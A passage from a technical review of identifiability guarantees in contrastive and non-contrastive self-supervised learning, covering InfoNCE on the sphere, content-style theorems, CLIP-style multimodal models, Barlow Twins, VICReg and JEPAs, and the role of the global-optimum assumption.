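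Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, replaced the segment number with any auxiliary variable u, such as a class label, the previous observation, or the sound that accompanies an image. The sources must be independent of each other given u. The network learns to tell real pairs (x, u) from pairs whose u comes from another observation. If u alters the sources' distributions in enough different ways, the network's features recover each source separately, up to an invertible function. This condition fails when u affects each source through a single term in the exponent of its density, as when u shifts only the mean of a Gaussian. A linear mixture then remains, as it did with time segments.

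If u is the previous observation, (x, u) is a positive pair and x with a shuffled u is a negative pair, so this setup is close to modern contrastive learning. But the proof that each source is recovered separately requires conditionally independent sources and a network with invertible features, and SimCLR's encoder is not designed to be invertible.

### Latent factors on a sphere

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues proved a theorem about InfoNCE itself, with an ordinary encoder, in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*. Because methods like SimCLR scale their outputs to length 1, the theorem puts the latent factors on a unit sphere as well. The vector z has N coordinates whose squares sum to 1, and random items are uniform over the sphere. The partner z′ follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is the counterpart on a sphere of a round bell curve:

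p(z′ | z) = exp(κ z·z′) / C

The concentration κ sets how close partners are, and C makes the density integrate to 1. With three coordinates and κ = 3.33, the cosine of the angle between partners averages 0.70. But the density is positive everywhere, and about 3.4% of partners are in the hemisphere opposite z.

The mixing function must never give two settings of the factors the same image, and the encoder must be differentiable. With infinitely many negatives and a temperature τ = 1/κ, every encoder that minimises InfoNCE then satisfies h(z) = Az for some orthogonal matrix A. An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths and angles, so it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. (If the network can also learn the length of its outputs, the temperature need not match, and a constant scale factor joins the ambiguity.)

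The proof treats the encoder as a model of how partners arise. Any encoder defines a density

q_h(z′ | z) = exp(h(z)·h(z′)/τ) / C_h(z)

where C_h(z) is the integral of the numerator over all z′ on the sphere. As the number of negatives grows, InfoNCE minus log K tends to Wang and Isola's limit, whose second term contains an average over random views. Random views are uniform on the sphere, so this average is C_h(z) divided by the sphere's area, and the whole limit becomes

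−E log q_h(z′ | z) − log(area of the sphere)

The first term is the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the encoder's model of it. It is lowest exactly when the two distributions are equal. Since h(z) = z gives q_h = p, equality is attainable, and every minimiser must have q_h = p. The rest of the proof relies on this exact equality, but it holds only approximately for an encoder whose loss is close to the minimum.

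Now set z′ = z. All the vectors have length 1, so both exponents equal κ, and therefore C_h(z) = C for every z. The constants cancel, which leaves

h(z)·h(z′) = z·z′ for all z and z′.

A map h that preserves dot products must be linear. Let e₁, …, e_N be the unit vectors along the coordinate axes. They are perpendicular to each other, so h(e₁), …, h(e_N) are perpendicular unit vectors too, and they form a new set of axes. The coordinate of h(z) along the i-th new axis is h(z)·h(e_i) = z·e_i = z_i. So h(z) has the same coordinates along the new axes as z has along the old ones, which means h is an orthogonal linear map.

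Zimmermann and colleagues reach this last conclusion by differentiating both sides, so they assume that the encoder is differentiable. Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) remove that assumption in Theorem 4.4 of *The Loss Is Not Enough*. They also address the fact that equal densities guarantee equal inner products only for almost all pairs, so the equation might fail at particular points such as e₁. They do this with an earlier result from *A Probabilistic Generalization of the Mazur-Ulam Theorem* (Zaliaduonis and Gatidis, 2026), which shows that a map that preserves distances between almost all pairs of points agrees almost everywhere with a rigid motion.

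A rotation preserves linear separability, because if a plane separates two classes in the true factors, the rotated plane separates them in the representation. Block-identifiability doesn't guarantee this, since it allows a nonlinear distortion that no linear classifier can undo. That distortion would be suboptimal under the contrastive objective because it changes the distances within positive pairs.

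### From rotations to single factors

The rotation remains because nothing in the data distinguishes one set of axes from another: both the uniform distribution and the von Mises-Fisher distribution look the same after a turn. Zimmermann and colleagues also prove versions in which the axes do matter. The latent space is now a convex body such as a box, random items are uniform inside it, and the partner's density falls with distance:

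p(z′ | z) ∝ exp(−λ δ(z, z′))

The loss must use the same distance δ as its measure of similarity. The argument is then the same as before. At z′ = z both distances are zero, so the normalising constants match and h preserves δ up to scale. Such a map between convex bodies is affine, meaning a linear map plus a shift.

Which linear maps preserve δ depends on the choice of δ. Every rotation preserves ordinary distance. This changes if δ adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate, which corresponds to a Laplace distribution. The step (1, 0) then has length 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1.41. Only linear maps that reorder the axes or flip their signs preserve this distance, so the encoder recovers every factor separately. To choose the right loss, the analyst must know the distribution of differences between partners.

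Natural video gives some evidence that the choice of distribution in the loss matters. Zimmermann and colleagues used outlines of pedestrians from street footage, with nearby frames as positive pairs. Most factors barely change between such frames while a few change a lot, a pattern that a Laplace distribution describes better than a Gaussian. With frames 0.05 seconds apart and no limits on the encoder's outputs, the Laplace version of the loss had a mean correlation coefficient of 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the Gaussian version.

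### How well recovery survives broken assumptions

In their main simulations, Zimmermann and colleagues passed ten latent factors through a random invertible network and trained an encoder on the output. When every assumption held, linear regression on the encoder's output recovered the factors with an R² of 0.994. The R² was 0.997 for an encoder trained directly on the true factors and 0.67 for the raw observations.

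The linear R² scores hardly changed when the researchers violated the assumptions. R² was 0.999 when partners were ten times as concentrated as the loss assumed, and also when partners followed a Laplace or Gaussian distribution on the sphere. It was between 0.981 and 0.990 when the factors had a Gaussian or Laplace distribution instead of a uniform one. R² fell sharply in one kind of case, when random items were more tightly concentrated than partners and positive pairs therefore looked like negative pairs.

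Recovering each factor separately was more sensitive to the setup. When the encoder's outputs were confined to a box, the mean correlation coefficient was at least 0.986, even when partners were drawn from a Gaussian distribution, a case the theorem excludes. The paper suggests that the box itself fixes the axes. When the outputs were unconstrained, training with a Gaussian loss gave a coefficient of only 0.58 to 0.60, as expected if the encoder had recovered the factors only up to a rotation.

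They then rendered 250,000 images of a coloured object under a spotlight. Ten factors controlled the object's position and rotation, the hues of object and ground, and the spotlight's position and colour. The results over three random seeds were:

| How partners differ | Encoder's output space | R², linear regression | Mean correlation coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian steps in the factors | box | 0.97 | 0.98 |
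| Laplace steps in the factors | box | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gaussian steps in the factors | unbounded | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian steps in the factors | sphere | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| SimCLR's image alterations | sphere | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Only the last row resembles ordinary practice, and it has the lowest R². Zimmermann and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the distribution that the loss assumes and the one that image alterations produce. But more than half of the drop from 0.97 appears one row earlier, where the partners are still Gaussian and the only change is that the encoder must map a box onto a sphere.

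The number of factors may matter too. In simulations from *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), InfoNCE's linear recovery of the factors worsened at high dimension when the width of its similarity function stayed fixed.

Other papers have loosened the assumptions. *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2023) proves identifiability for four contrastive losses without requiring independent factors. The AnInfoNCE loss, from *InfoNCE* (2024), allows some factors to vary more than others.

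### Stronger assumptions, stronger conclusion

Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume little about the distributions, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues fix the distribution of the factors and the form of the changes, leaving only the concentration open. These stronger assumptions let them recover all the factors instead of a block, up to a rotation instead of an arbitrary function. Their theorem also applies directly to InfoNCE, without substituting an entropy term, because for uniform factors the average over negatives equals the normalising constant of the model density.

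For von Kügelgen and colleagues, the best encoder gives both views in a pair the same representation, whereas in the sphere model it keeps partners as far apart, on average, as their true factors. With three coordinates and κ = 3.33, the squared distance averages about 0.6. An encoder that reduced this distance would no longer match the distribution of partners, and this match determines the geometry.

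A question from information theory makes the difference precise. Gács and Körner asked in 1973 whether two variables share anything that can be worked out exactly from either one alone, as Karakasis and Saad (2026) recount in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*. For most distributions of practical interest, the answer is no. Content is shared in this sense, since either view determines it. Von Mises-Fisher pairs share nothing in this sense, because given one view, the other can lie anywhere on the sphere, so a function that always took the same value on both would have to be constant. The data that Zimmermann and colleagues assume therefore contain no content for von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem to recover.

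### When some factors never change

Real augmentations usually leave at least one factor unchanged. For example, if none of them moves the object, its position is the same in both views. In the simulations that violated the assumptions, however, all ten factors still varied between views.

Such data violate a support condition that Zaliaduonis and colleagues call the diversity condition. For almost every z, z's partner must have a positive probability of landing in any region of latent space where a random item has a positive probability of landing. The von Mises-Fisher distribution meets the condition because its density is positive everywhere. If one coordinate never changes between z and its partner, the partner always lies in a slice of the sphere where a random item lands with probability zero.

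To analyse this case they write z = (u, v), where u stays fixed and v varies. The partner is (u, v′), with v′ drawn from a von Mises-Fisher distribution on the slice, while the negatives still come from the whole sphere. Their Theorem 4.5 says that no orthogonal map minimises the limiting loss. The proof compares the true factors with the map

h_λ(u, v) = (u, λv) / ‖(u, λv)‖

for λ slightly below 1. This map shrinks the varying coordinates and then stretches the whole vector back to length 1. For example, take z = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and z′ = (0.6, 0, 0.8), with the first coordinate fixed. Their inner product is 0.36. With λ = 0.9 it rises to 0.41, because the part on which the partners agree now has more weight.

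Shrinking also increases the uniformity term, because the points are no longer evenly spread. An even spread minimises this term, so for λ near 1 the increase grows with the square of 1 − λ, while the improvement in alignment grows in proportion to 1 − λ. For λ close enough to 1, the improvement is larger than the increase. All orthogonal maps have the same loss as the true factors, so h_λ has a lower loss than any of them.

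Zaliaduonis and colleagues describe the support condition as necessary for recovery up to an orthogonal map, but this proof covers only the case of fixed coordinates. A partner that always lay within 60 degrees of z would also violate the condition, even though every factor would vary. The shrinking map would then bring no gain in proportion to 1 − λ, because partners scatter evenly in all directions around z, and the theorem does not establish which encoder would be best. Zimmermann and colleagues' simulations suggest that having partners far from z matters little in practice. Their Gaussian partners on the sphere were typically only about 9 degrees from z, and R² was still 0.999.

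### Why the best encoder drops what varies

The map h_λ shows that the true factors are not optimal, but it isn't the optimum itself. One can work out the loss of several encoders for the setting of Zaliaduonis and colleagues' experiments, with three coordinates, one of them fixed, a temperature of 0.3 and about 2,000 candidates:

| Encoder | Alignment term | Uniformity term | InfoNCE loss |
|---|---|---|---|
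| Outputs the true factors, or any rotation of them | −2.96 | 1.43 | 6.08 |
| Shrinks the varying coordinates to zero | −3.33 | 2.64 | 6.91 |
| Ignores the varying coordinates and spreads the fixed one over the whole sphere | −3.33 | 1.43 | 5.70 |

Shrinking v completely sends every item to one of two opposite points, which is worse than not shrinking it at all. The encoder in the last row avoids this by laying out the values of u along a curve that winds over the entire sphere, like thread on a ball. It attains the lowest possible value of both terms, so no encoder can do better. Any encoder that attains this minimum must give partners identical outputs. Since v′ can fall anywhere on the slice, the encoder's output can't depend on v.

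This is the content-style result again, with the fixed coordinate u as the content and v as the style, which the minimiser discards. Von Kügelgen and colleagues count this as success because they only require the encoder to recover the content. The same encoder fails by the standard of Zaliaduonis and colleagues, who require it to recover all of z, including its geometry.

Their synthetic tests bear this out. They used five processes to turn points on the sphere into observations, and trained a generic network on each, with five random seeds. The average R² scores for linear regression were:

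| Generating process | All coordinates vary, InfoNCE | One coordinate fixed, InfoNCE | One coordinate fixed, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the factors | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Linear map to seven dimensions | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Random invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Separate rotations of slices of the sphere | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

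When all coordinates varied, recovery was nearly perfect, even for the fourth process, which has jumps. Recovery was poor when one coordinate was fixed, though less so for the spiral. The spiral's results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.33), and another five runs averaged only 0.33.

Poor optimisation doesn't seem to explain the failures. For the process that leaves the factors unchanged, the average final loss was 5.71, almost exactly the lowest possible value. An encoder that represented only u, in a linearly readable form, would score an R² of 0.33, so a score of 0.06 means that linear regression could barely use even the fixed coordinate in the form the encoder gave it. Encoding the coordinate along a winding curve would have this effect. Wherever the researchers could build an encoder to invert the particular process, it ended with a higher loss but recovered the factors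 with an R² of at least 0.88.

In a test with ten coordinates and a linear process, fixing one coordinate across partners cut R² from 0.97 to 0.02. With nine fixed, R² was still only 0.30, although nearly all of z was then content. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' main simulation, where linear regression did recover the content, the encoder had exactly as many outputs as there were content variables. Here it usually had more, so it could spread the content nonlinearly across the extra outputs. With all ten coordinates fixed, so that partners had identical factors, R² was 0.03. Identical partners provide no information about distances, and any encoder with evenly spread outputs is then optimal.

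### Negatives from the same slice

Fixed coordinates cause trouble because partners lie on a slice of the sphere, while the negatives cover all of it. Zaliaduonis and colleagues therefore propose a corrected loss that draws negatives uniformly from the slice containing z. Theorem 4.6 states that every orthogonal map minimises this loss when κ = 1/τ. As in the original theorem, this is because the encoder's model of partners can now match their true distribution exactly.

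Other maps also minimise the corrected loss. Suppose an encoder applies a spiral map, which rotates v by an angle that depends on u. The loss only compares points with the same u, so both points rotate by the same angle and their inner product doesn't change. The spiral map therefore has the same loss as the true factors. The loss depends on the geometry within each slice of constant u, but not on how the slices line up.

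The correction also requires negatives that share the fixed factors, which are unknown in real data. Zaliaduonis and colleagues suggest using further alterations of the same image instead, though they present the loss mainly as a theoretical diagnostic. But the partner and the negatives then come from the same distribution, so nothing distinguishes the partner from the negatives, and a constant encoder attains the lowest possible loss.

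In the synthetic tests, where the factors are available, the corrected loss brought R² to between 0.60 and 0.65 for all five processes. Theorem 4.6 assumes that partners differ by wider angles on the small slices near the poles, but the paper's sampling procedure uses the same spread of angles on every slice, so these tests are not quite a test of the theorem. For pairs sampled this way, the best-fitting encoder outputs the direction of v and nothing about u, which would give an R² of 0.62.

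## Which other training methods have such guarantees?

The proof that a minimiser ignores style assumes that the views in a training pair share their content and that everything else can vary while the content stays fixed. The views could be a photograph and its caption, or several medical tests on the same patient, instead of two alterations of one photograph. Other training methods use no negative pairs, and their guarantees depend much more on the data.

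### Images with captions

Models such as CLIP train one encoder for images and another for text, so that a photograph and its caption get similar representations. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, extended the content-style model to such pairs. The image is x₁ = f₁(c, s, m₁) and the caption is x₂ = f₂(c, s′, m₂). Both contain the content c, and s′ is a random modification of the style s. The factors m₁ and m₂ each affect only one of the two, as lighting affects only the image and phrasing only the caption. The mixing functions f₁ and f₂ may be completely different, provided each is smooth and has a smooth inverse. The two encoders together minimise

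E ‖g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂)‖ − ½ [H(g₁(x₁)) + H(g₂(x₂))]

and each has as many outputs, all between 0 and 1, as there are content factors.

The lowest possible loss is again zero, so minimisers satisfy g₁(x₁) = g₂(x₂) with probability 1. The right side doesn't involve m₁. If the image encoder's output changed with the lighting, it could not equal the text encoder's output for the same caption under every lighting, so it cannot depend on lighting. The text encoder's output cannot depend on phrasing for the same reason, and the earlier argument about small changes rules out dependence on style. Both encoders therefore compute the same function of the content.

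Daunhawer and colleagues' Theorem 1 also states that this function is invertible. That claim is false when there are two or more content factors, because the counterexample to Theorem 4.4 of von Kügelgen and colleagues, a map that wraps a square several times around a disc, also has zero loss here. As with Theorem 4.4, the function is only guaranteed to be locally invertible.

In simulations by Daunhawer and colleagues, regression recovered the content with an R² of at least 0.95, while the R² for m₁ and m₂ was 0.00 in every setting. They also rendered images of objects, with captions giving each object's shape, position and colour. Colour counted as style because the captions took their colour names from one of three palettes at random. The encoders captured shape and position well once they had three or four outputs, and with more outputs they also captured colour.

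Von Kügelgen and colleagues had seen the same use of spare capacity in their simulation. The theorem didn't predict that a classifier could tell, with 48–80% accuracy, which of five phrasings a caption used. Daunhawer and colleagues suspect this happened because phrasing is discrete, whereas the theorem assumes continuous factors.

Real captions omit some details of an image and get others wrong, and Cai and colleagues model both faults. If an image shows a large black cat and the caption mentions a red cat, the caption omits the size and alters the colour, so only the shape is preserved. Their Theorem 4.1 states that, at the minimum of the loss, both encoders depend only on the factors that captions mention and never alter.

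This result holds however rarely the captions are wrong. If one caption in a thousand had a random colour, encoders that used colour would disagree on that caption, and their loss would be above the minimum. More data with the same kind of captions wouldn't help. Trained encoders may well tolerate rare errors, but the experiments hardly test this because they altered factors often, with a probability of 0.75 in the simulations and 0.9 in one set of real images.

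Web captions usually omit details of the image. In LAION-400M, a large collection of images with captions, Cai and colleagues found that the average colour term appeared in 2.16% of captions and the average term for photo editing in 0.0118%. Two CLIP models trained on this collection recognised animals and objects better than emotions or character traits. That fits the theorem, but emotions may also be harder to see, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

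### Many partial views

*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies any number of views, each a smooth, invertible function of its own subset of the factors. The factors may depend on each other. In medicine, for example, an X-ray may show a broken bone, an MRI scan the damage to the tissue around it, and a blood test an infection. Theorem 3.2 extends the loss above by summing the alignment term over all pairs of views, and shows that the encoders recover the block of factors common to all views.

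The running example has six factors and four views. View 1 lacks factor 6, view 2 lacks factor 4, view 3 lacks factor 5 and view 4 lacks factor 3. Views 1 and 2 share factors 1, 2, 3 and 5, while all four views share only factors 1 and 2. Theorem 3.2 would require new encoders for each of the eleven groups of two or more views, whereas Theorem 3.8 requires only one encoder per view. Theorem 3.8 adds switches that choose which coordinates to compare within each group, and it selects the minimisers that share the most coordinates.

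This conflicts with the entropy term. Maximum entropy makes the coordinates independent, but if the true factors are dependent, coordinates that separate them must be dependent too. Yao and colleagues avoid the conflict by passing each representation through an additional function and measuring the entropy of the output.

Once two blocks are known, their overlap is always recoverable, and the rest of each block is recoverable if it is independent of the overlap. In the example, views 1, 2 and 3 share factors 1, 2 and 3. Removing factors 1 and 2, which all four views share, isolates factor 3, provided it is independent of them. Factors 4, 5 and 6 can be isolated in the same way. These rules cannot separate factors 1 and 2 from each other, because the two appear together in every view.

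Theorems 3.2 and 3.8 both rely on uniform outputs to establish invertibility, so the wrapped square limits them too when a block contains several factors. This problem did not appear in the experiments. With two images and a caption, a single training run recovered the content blocks that earlier papers had recovered separately, although the researchers supplied the correct switches in this test.

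*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee that doesn't require views to share the values of their factors. It requires only that some property of a block of factors stay the same across datasets, such as the block's distribution or how the block changes from one time step to the next. Theorem 3.1 states that an encoder recovers the block, up to an invertible function, if it preserves this property and loses no information about the block. Any dependence on factors outside the block must break the property. The paper derives 30 earlier results as special cases, though not the results that use auxiliary variables in nonlinear ICA. The wrapped square doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that no information is lost, but maximising entropy does not guarantee that this assumption holds.

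Causal representation learning usually explains the recovery of latent factors by interventions on causes. Yao and colleagues tested whether the intervention has to make causal sense. In a chain where z₁ influences z₂ and z₂ influences z₃, they gave z₂ a new distribution but let z₃ keep responding to the old value of z₂, which no real intervention could do. The distributions of z₁ and z₃ stayed the same, and the encoder recovered them with an R² of 0.86 and 0.87, compared with 0.07 for z₂. Invariance was therefore enough to recover z₁ and z₃, but factors outside every invariant block are generally not identifiable.

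### Each training item as its own class

DIET replaces pairs with a classification task. Every training image is its own class, and the encoder, followed by a linear classifier, is trained to predict which image a given view came from. Reizinger and colleagues connect DIET to InfoNCE and describe both methods as identifiable. DIET differs from InfoNCE in that it computes its loss over the whole dataset instead of a batch.

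A simple model shows how the guarantee arises. Put the latent factors on a sphere, give item i a centre v_i, and let its views scatter around the centre with density proportional to exp(κ v_i·z). If all items are equally common, the log-odds that a view came from item i and not item 1 are κ(v_i − v₁)·z. The classifier has a weight vector w_i for each item, and its log-odds are (w_i − w₁)·h(z). At the minimum of the loss the two must agree:

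(w_i − w₁)·h(z) = κ(v_i − v₁)·z for every item i.

If the differences v_i − v₁ span the latent space, and the encoder has as many outputs as there are factors, these equations imply that h(z) = Az for an invertible matrix A. This is linear identifiability. The argument is nearly the same as for time segments, with items in place of segments.

The model needs unlimited views of each item but only finitely many items, and the views of different items must overlap. If every view revealed its source with certainty, the true log-odds would be infinite, and the equations would no longer determine the geometry.

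### Methods without negative pairs

BYOL and SimSiam use no negative pairs and no loss term that spreads the representations out. A small network, the predictor, predicts the representation of one view from that of the other. During each update, a stop-gradient holds the target representation fixed, so gradients flow only through the predicting side. SimSiam uses the same encoder on both sides, while BYOL computes the target with a moving average of the encoder's past weights.

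In non-contrastive methods, a constant encoder makes the prediction error zero, so no theorem can show that every global minimiser of this error recovers the content. Encoders rarely collapse this way in practice because of how training proceeds, so a guarantee would have to analyse the training process. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call this way of avoiding collapse "architectural regularisation", and none of their three theorems covers it. In 2025 Reizinger and colleagues still listed theory for non-contrastive methods as missing.

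Even if collapse were excluded, zero error would not determine the encoder. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that if an encoder g and a predictor p have zero error, then so do Ag(x) and Ap(A⁻¹y) for any invertible matrix A. With a flexible predictor, A can be replaced by any invertible function, so zero error alone can't establish even linear identifiability.

The Barlow Twins loss includes a term that discourages collapse. It correlates every coordinate of one view's representation with every coordinate of the other's, and pushes the resulting matrix towards the identity. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that the encoder they construct to prove Theorem 4.4, which is perfectly aligned and has uniform outputs, also minimises this loss. They add that other minimisers of the Barlow Twins loss may not minimise their own loss.

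For example, suppose the content is c₁ and c₂, independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the encoder returns (c₁, c₁²). Both outputs are the same in the two views, so each correlates perfectly with its counterpart. They are uncorrelated with each other because the positive and negative values of c₁ cancel out. The matrix is therefore exactly the identity, even though the outputs contain no information about c₂. So a smooth minimiser of this loss, which must ignore style, can also lose content.

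VICReg combines alignment with two penalties, one on coordinates whose variance is too small and one on covariances between coordinates. The same encoder, rescaled to have enough variance, also minimises this loss. So when content is fixed between the views, neither method guarantees that the encoder preserves it. This changes when every factor varies between the views.

### Gaussian representations and predictive architectures

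A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the representation of one observation, such as the next frame of a video, from that of a related one, without reconstructing pixels. Many JEPAs avoid collapse with stop-gradients. LeJEPA instead aligns the two representations directly and pushes their overall distribution towards a standard Gaussian, in which all coordinates are independent and have variance 1.

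*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* contains the first identifiability theorem for a JEPA. The N latent factors are standard Gaussian, and the partner is

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. The encoder has N outputs, and the theorem assumes that their distribution is exactly standard Gaussian. The alignment loss is then at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and only maps of the form h(z) = Qz, with Q orthogonal, reach this value. The best encoder thus recovers all the factors up to a rotation or reflection.

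The proof splits each output into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, using the Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with each other under a Gaussian. The part of degree d has correlation ρᵈ across the pair. If w_d is its share of the output's variance, the total correlation is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

which is at most ρ, and equals ρ only if the output is purely linear. Any curvature therefore increases the loss. With two factors and ρ = 0.9, returning the true factors costs 0.40. The encoder (z₁, (z₁² − 1)/√2), which is the Barlow Twins counterexample adapted to Gaussian data, costs 0.58.

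The argument requires only that the outputs be uncorrelated and have variance 1, so it also applies to VICReg when its penalties are fully satisfied. It applies to Barlow Twins for these data too, because no output can have a correlation above ρ with its counterpart, only linear outputs reach ρ, and zero correlation between different outputs makes their directions perpendicular. The encoder doesn't have to be smooth, and a folded map is never optimal because it isn't linear. In simulations with up to 2,048 factors, LeJEPA and VICReg both recovered the factors with a linear R² above 0.999.

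*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* also proves that if the factors are independent, change by additive noise and have the same distribution in both views, linear recovery from uncorrelated outputs is guaranteed only for Gaussian factors. The alignment loss is lowest for the functions of the factors that change least between views, and those functions are nonlinear for any other distribution.

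That uniqueness holds for factors that range over ordinary flat space, but viewing directions lie on a sphere and the angles of a two-jointed arm lie on a torus. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the partner arises by random drift along such a surface and requires the representations to have the same distribution as the factors. Its Theorem 4.3 gives recovery up to a rotation or reflection whenever the coordinates are the slowest-changing functions. This condition holds for a uniform sphere and for a uniform torus whose circles have equal radii. However, the engineer must know the right shape beforehand. In the paper's experiments, a target distribution of the wrong shape distorted the representation.

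### From rotations to separate factors

A rotation can blend factors that an engineer would like to keep apart. *SplitJEPA* (2026) notes that it can even mix factors that stay the same under some change with factors that vary, and shows that sufficiently diverse kinds of pairs resolve this ambiguity. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, use actions for a similar purpose. Their encoder observes a system before and after a known action, such as a motor command to a robot, and minimises

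−E log p(y′ | y, a) − λH(y′)

where y and y′ are the representations before and after action a, and p is a learned model of the transition. According to their Theorem 3.3, every smooth minimiser with λ > 1 recovers each factor separately, up to a reordering and an invertible function of each.

The main condition is that the actions affect the factors in enough different ways. With d factors, there must be 2d + 1 actions whose effects on the slope and curvature of each factor's log-density are linearly independent. If each factor follows a Gaussian with variance σ² after an action, the curvature is −1/σ². Actions that shift only the mean leave this curvature unchanged, so the condition fails. Actions must also change the variance, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Nonlinear ICA with auxiliary variables has the same weakness.

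The entropy term causes the same problem with dependent factors that Yao and colleagues encountered. If the transition model is fully flexible, the loss reaches its minimum only when the outputs are uniform, and hence independent. When two factors are correlated because both depend on the same earlier state, an encoder that blends them into independent outputs has a lower loss than one that keeps them separate. The theorem therefore needs at least one further restriction: either the factors are independent at each moment, or the transition model must predict each coordinate separately, as in the version that Liu and colleagues train.

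All the positive results in the table assume a global minimiser of the population loss.

| Method and data | What the encoder recovers | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Image and caption, alignment plus entropy | Factors that captions state and never alter | Invertible function for one factor, locally invertible for several |
| Many partial views, alignment plus entropy | Factors shared by each group of views | The same |
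| DIET, views scattered around item centres on a sphere | All factors | Invertible linear map |
| BYOL and SimSiam | No guarantee | A constant encoder also has zero error |
| Barlow Twins and VICReg, fixed content | No style, but possibly only part of the content | Content may be lost |
| LeJEPA and VICReg, Gaussian factors | All factors | Rotation or reflection |
| Barlow Twins, Gaussian factors | All factors | Rotation or reflection, and the scale of each output |
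| JEPA matched to a uniform sphere | All factors | Rotation or reflection |
| JEPA with sufficiently varied actions | Each factor separately | Order, and an invertible function of each factor |

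## What does assuming a global optimum on infinite data contribute to the proofs?

Each proof of the positive theorems so far uses the assumption of a global minimiser in one line, to turn an inequality into an equation.

### From an inequality to an equation

Theorem 4.3 of von Kügelgen and colleagues, which concerns invertible encoders, is the simplest case. Write D for the distance between the content outputs of the two views in a pair. The alignment loss is E[D²], and every encoder satisfies

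E[D²] ≥ 0

because squares are never negative. The true inverse f⁻¹ attains 0, so every minimiser has E[D²] = 0. An average of non-negative numbers can only be zero if the numbers themselves are zero, except on a set of probability zero. So every minimiser satisfies

D = 0 with probability 1.

A fact about an average has become a fact about almost every pair. The step needs the average to run over the true distribution, the encoder to sit exactly at the minimum, and some admissible encoder to reach 0. The other proofs contain the same step with different inequalities:

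| Theorem | Inequality that holds for every encoder | What equality implies |
|---|---|---|
| Content and style, invertible encoder | Alignment loss ≥ 0 | Both views have the same content output |
| Content and style, entropy term | Alignment loss − entropy ≥ 0 | Both views have the same output, and outputs are uniform |
| Factors on a sphere, InfoNCE | Cross-entropy ≥ entropy of the true partner distribution | The encoder's model of partners equals the true distribution |
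| Gaussian factors, LeJEPA | Alignment loss ≥ 2(1 − ρ)N | Every output is linear in the factors |

### Why the contradiction needs the equation

The content-style proofs next suppose that the output depends on style. The argument about small changes in style then gives

P(D > 0) > 0

which contradicts D = 0 with probability 1. The argument puts no lower bound on this probability or on the size of D. The offending pairs could be one in a billion and differ by a billionth.

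If the encoder is only close to the minimum, with E[D²] = 0.0001, at most 1% of pairs can differ by 0.1 or more, since a larger share would push the average too high. But any number of pairs can differ slightly. For example, if c and s are uniform between 0 and 1 and the augmentation redraws s, a content output of c + 0.01s has an alignment loss of only about 0.00002, even though the two views of almost every item differ, so the contradiction no longer arises.

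The proof that a single content variable is recovered invertibly also relies on the outputs having a density of exactly 1 everywhere. For a uniform content variable u, an encoder could return u up to 0.99 and then turn back, so that 0.985 and 0.995 give the same output. The outputs would then have density 2 between 0.98 and 0.99 and density 0 above that, which adds 0.02 × log 2, or about 0.014, to the loss. Rounding off the corner makes the encoder smooth and barely changes the loss. An encoder with a loss of about 0.014 can therefore merge content values for 2% of items.

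The proof needs unlimited data to conclude that D = 0 "with probability 1", because this probability is over the true distribution. Zero alignment loss on m training pairs shows only that D = 0 for those m pairs. If one pair in a million has D > 0, a random sample of a million pairs has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Because the proof gives no lower bound on P(D > 0), no sample size is large enough to detect such pairs reliably for every encoder. Training makes this worse because the encoder is chosen using the sampled pairs and can overfit them.

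### What the assumption buys

The proofs don't depend on how the encoder was found. Their conclusions hold for a convolutional network or a transformer, with any optimiser and random seed, as long as the encoder attains the global minimum and meets each theorem's other conditions, such as smoothness.

Separate training runs must therefore agree, up to the stated ambiguity. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, call agreement between runs statistical identifiability and agreement with the true factors structural identifiability. If two runs return h₁(c) and h₂(c), and both functions are invertible, then h₁∘h₂⁻¹ maps the second representation to the first, so structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. The converse fails because all runs could agree on the wrong factor.

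Nelson and colleagues also define "near-identifiability", which still assumes optimality. Their definition compares exact minimisers of the expected loss and allows two of them to differ by up to ε after a simple transformation such as a rotation. For an inner layer of a network whose final outputs are identifiable, they bound ε by a constant times √(2L + L²), where the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The square root is about 0.14 even when L is 0.01.

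The assumption also separates what the data determine from how an algorithm searches for it. In the sphere model, every rotation of the true factors attains the same minimum loss. So if two training runs differ by a rotation, an engineer can't choose between them by collecting more data of the same kind or using a better optimiser. A different loss, different pairs, or a restriction on the encoder might distinguish them.

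That last option also limits the negative theorems. Zaliaduonis and colleagues say their theorem about fixed factors concerns the limiting objective, "not about finite-sample optimization dynamics". An encoder that cannot represent the distorted map may still recover the factors, and their purpose-built encoders did.

### What the assumption sets aside

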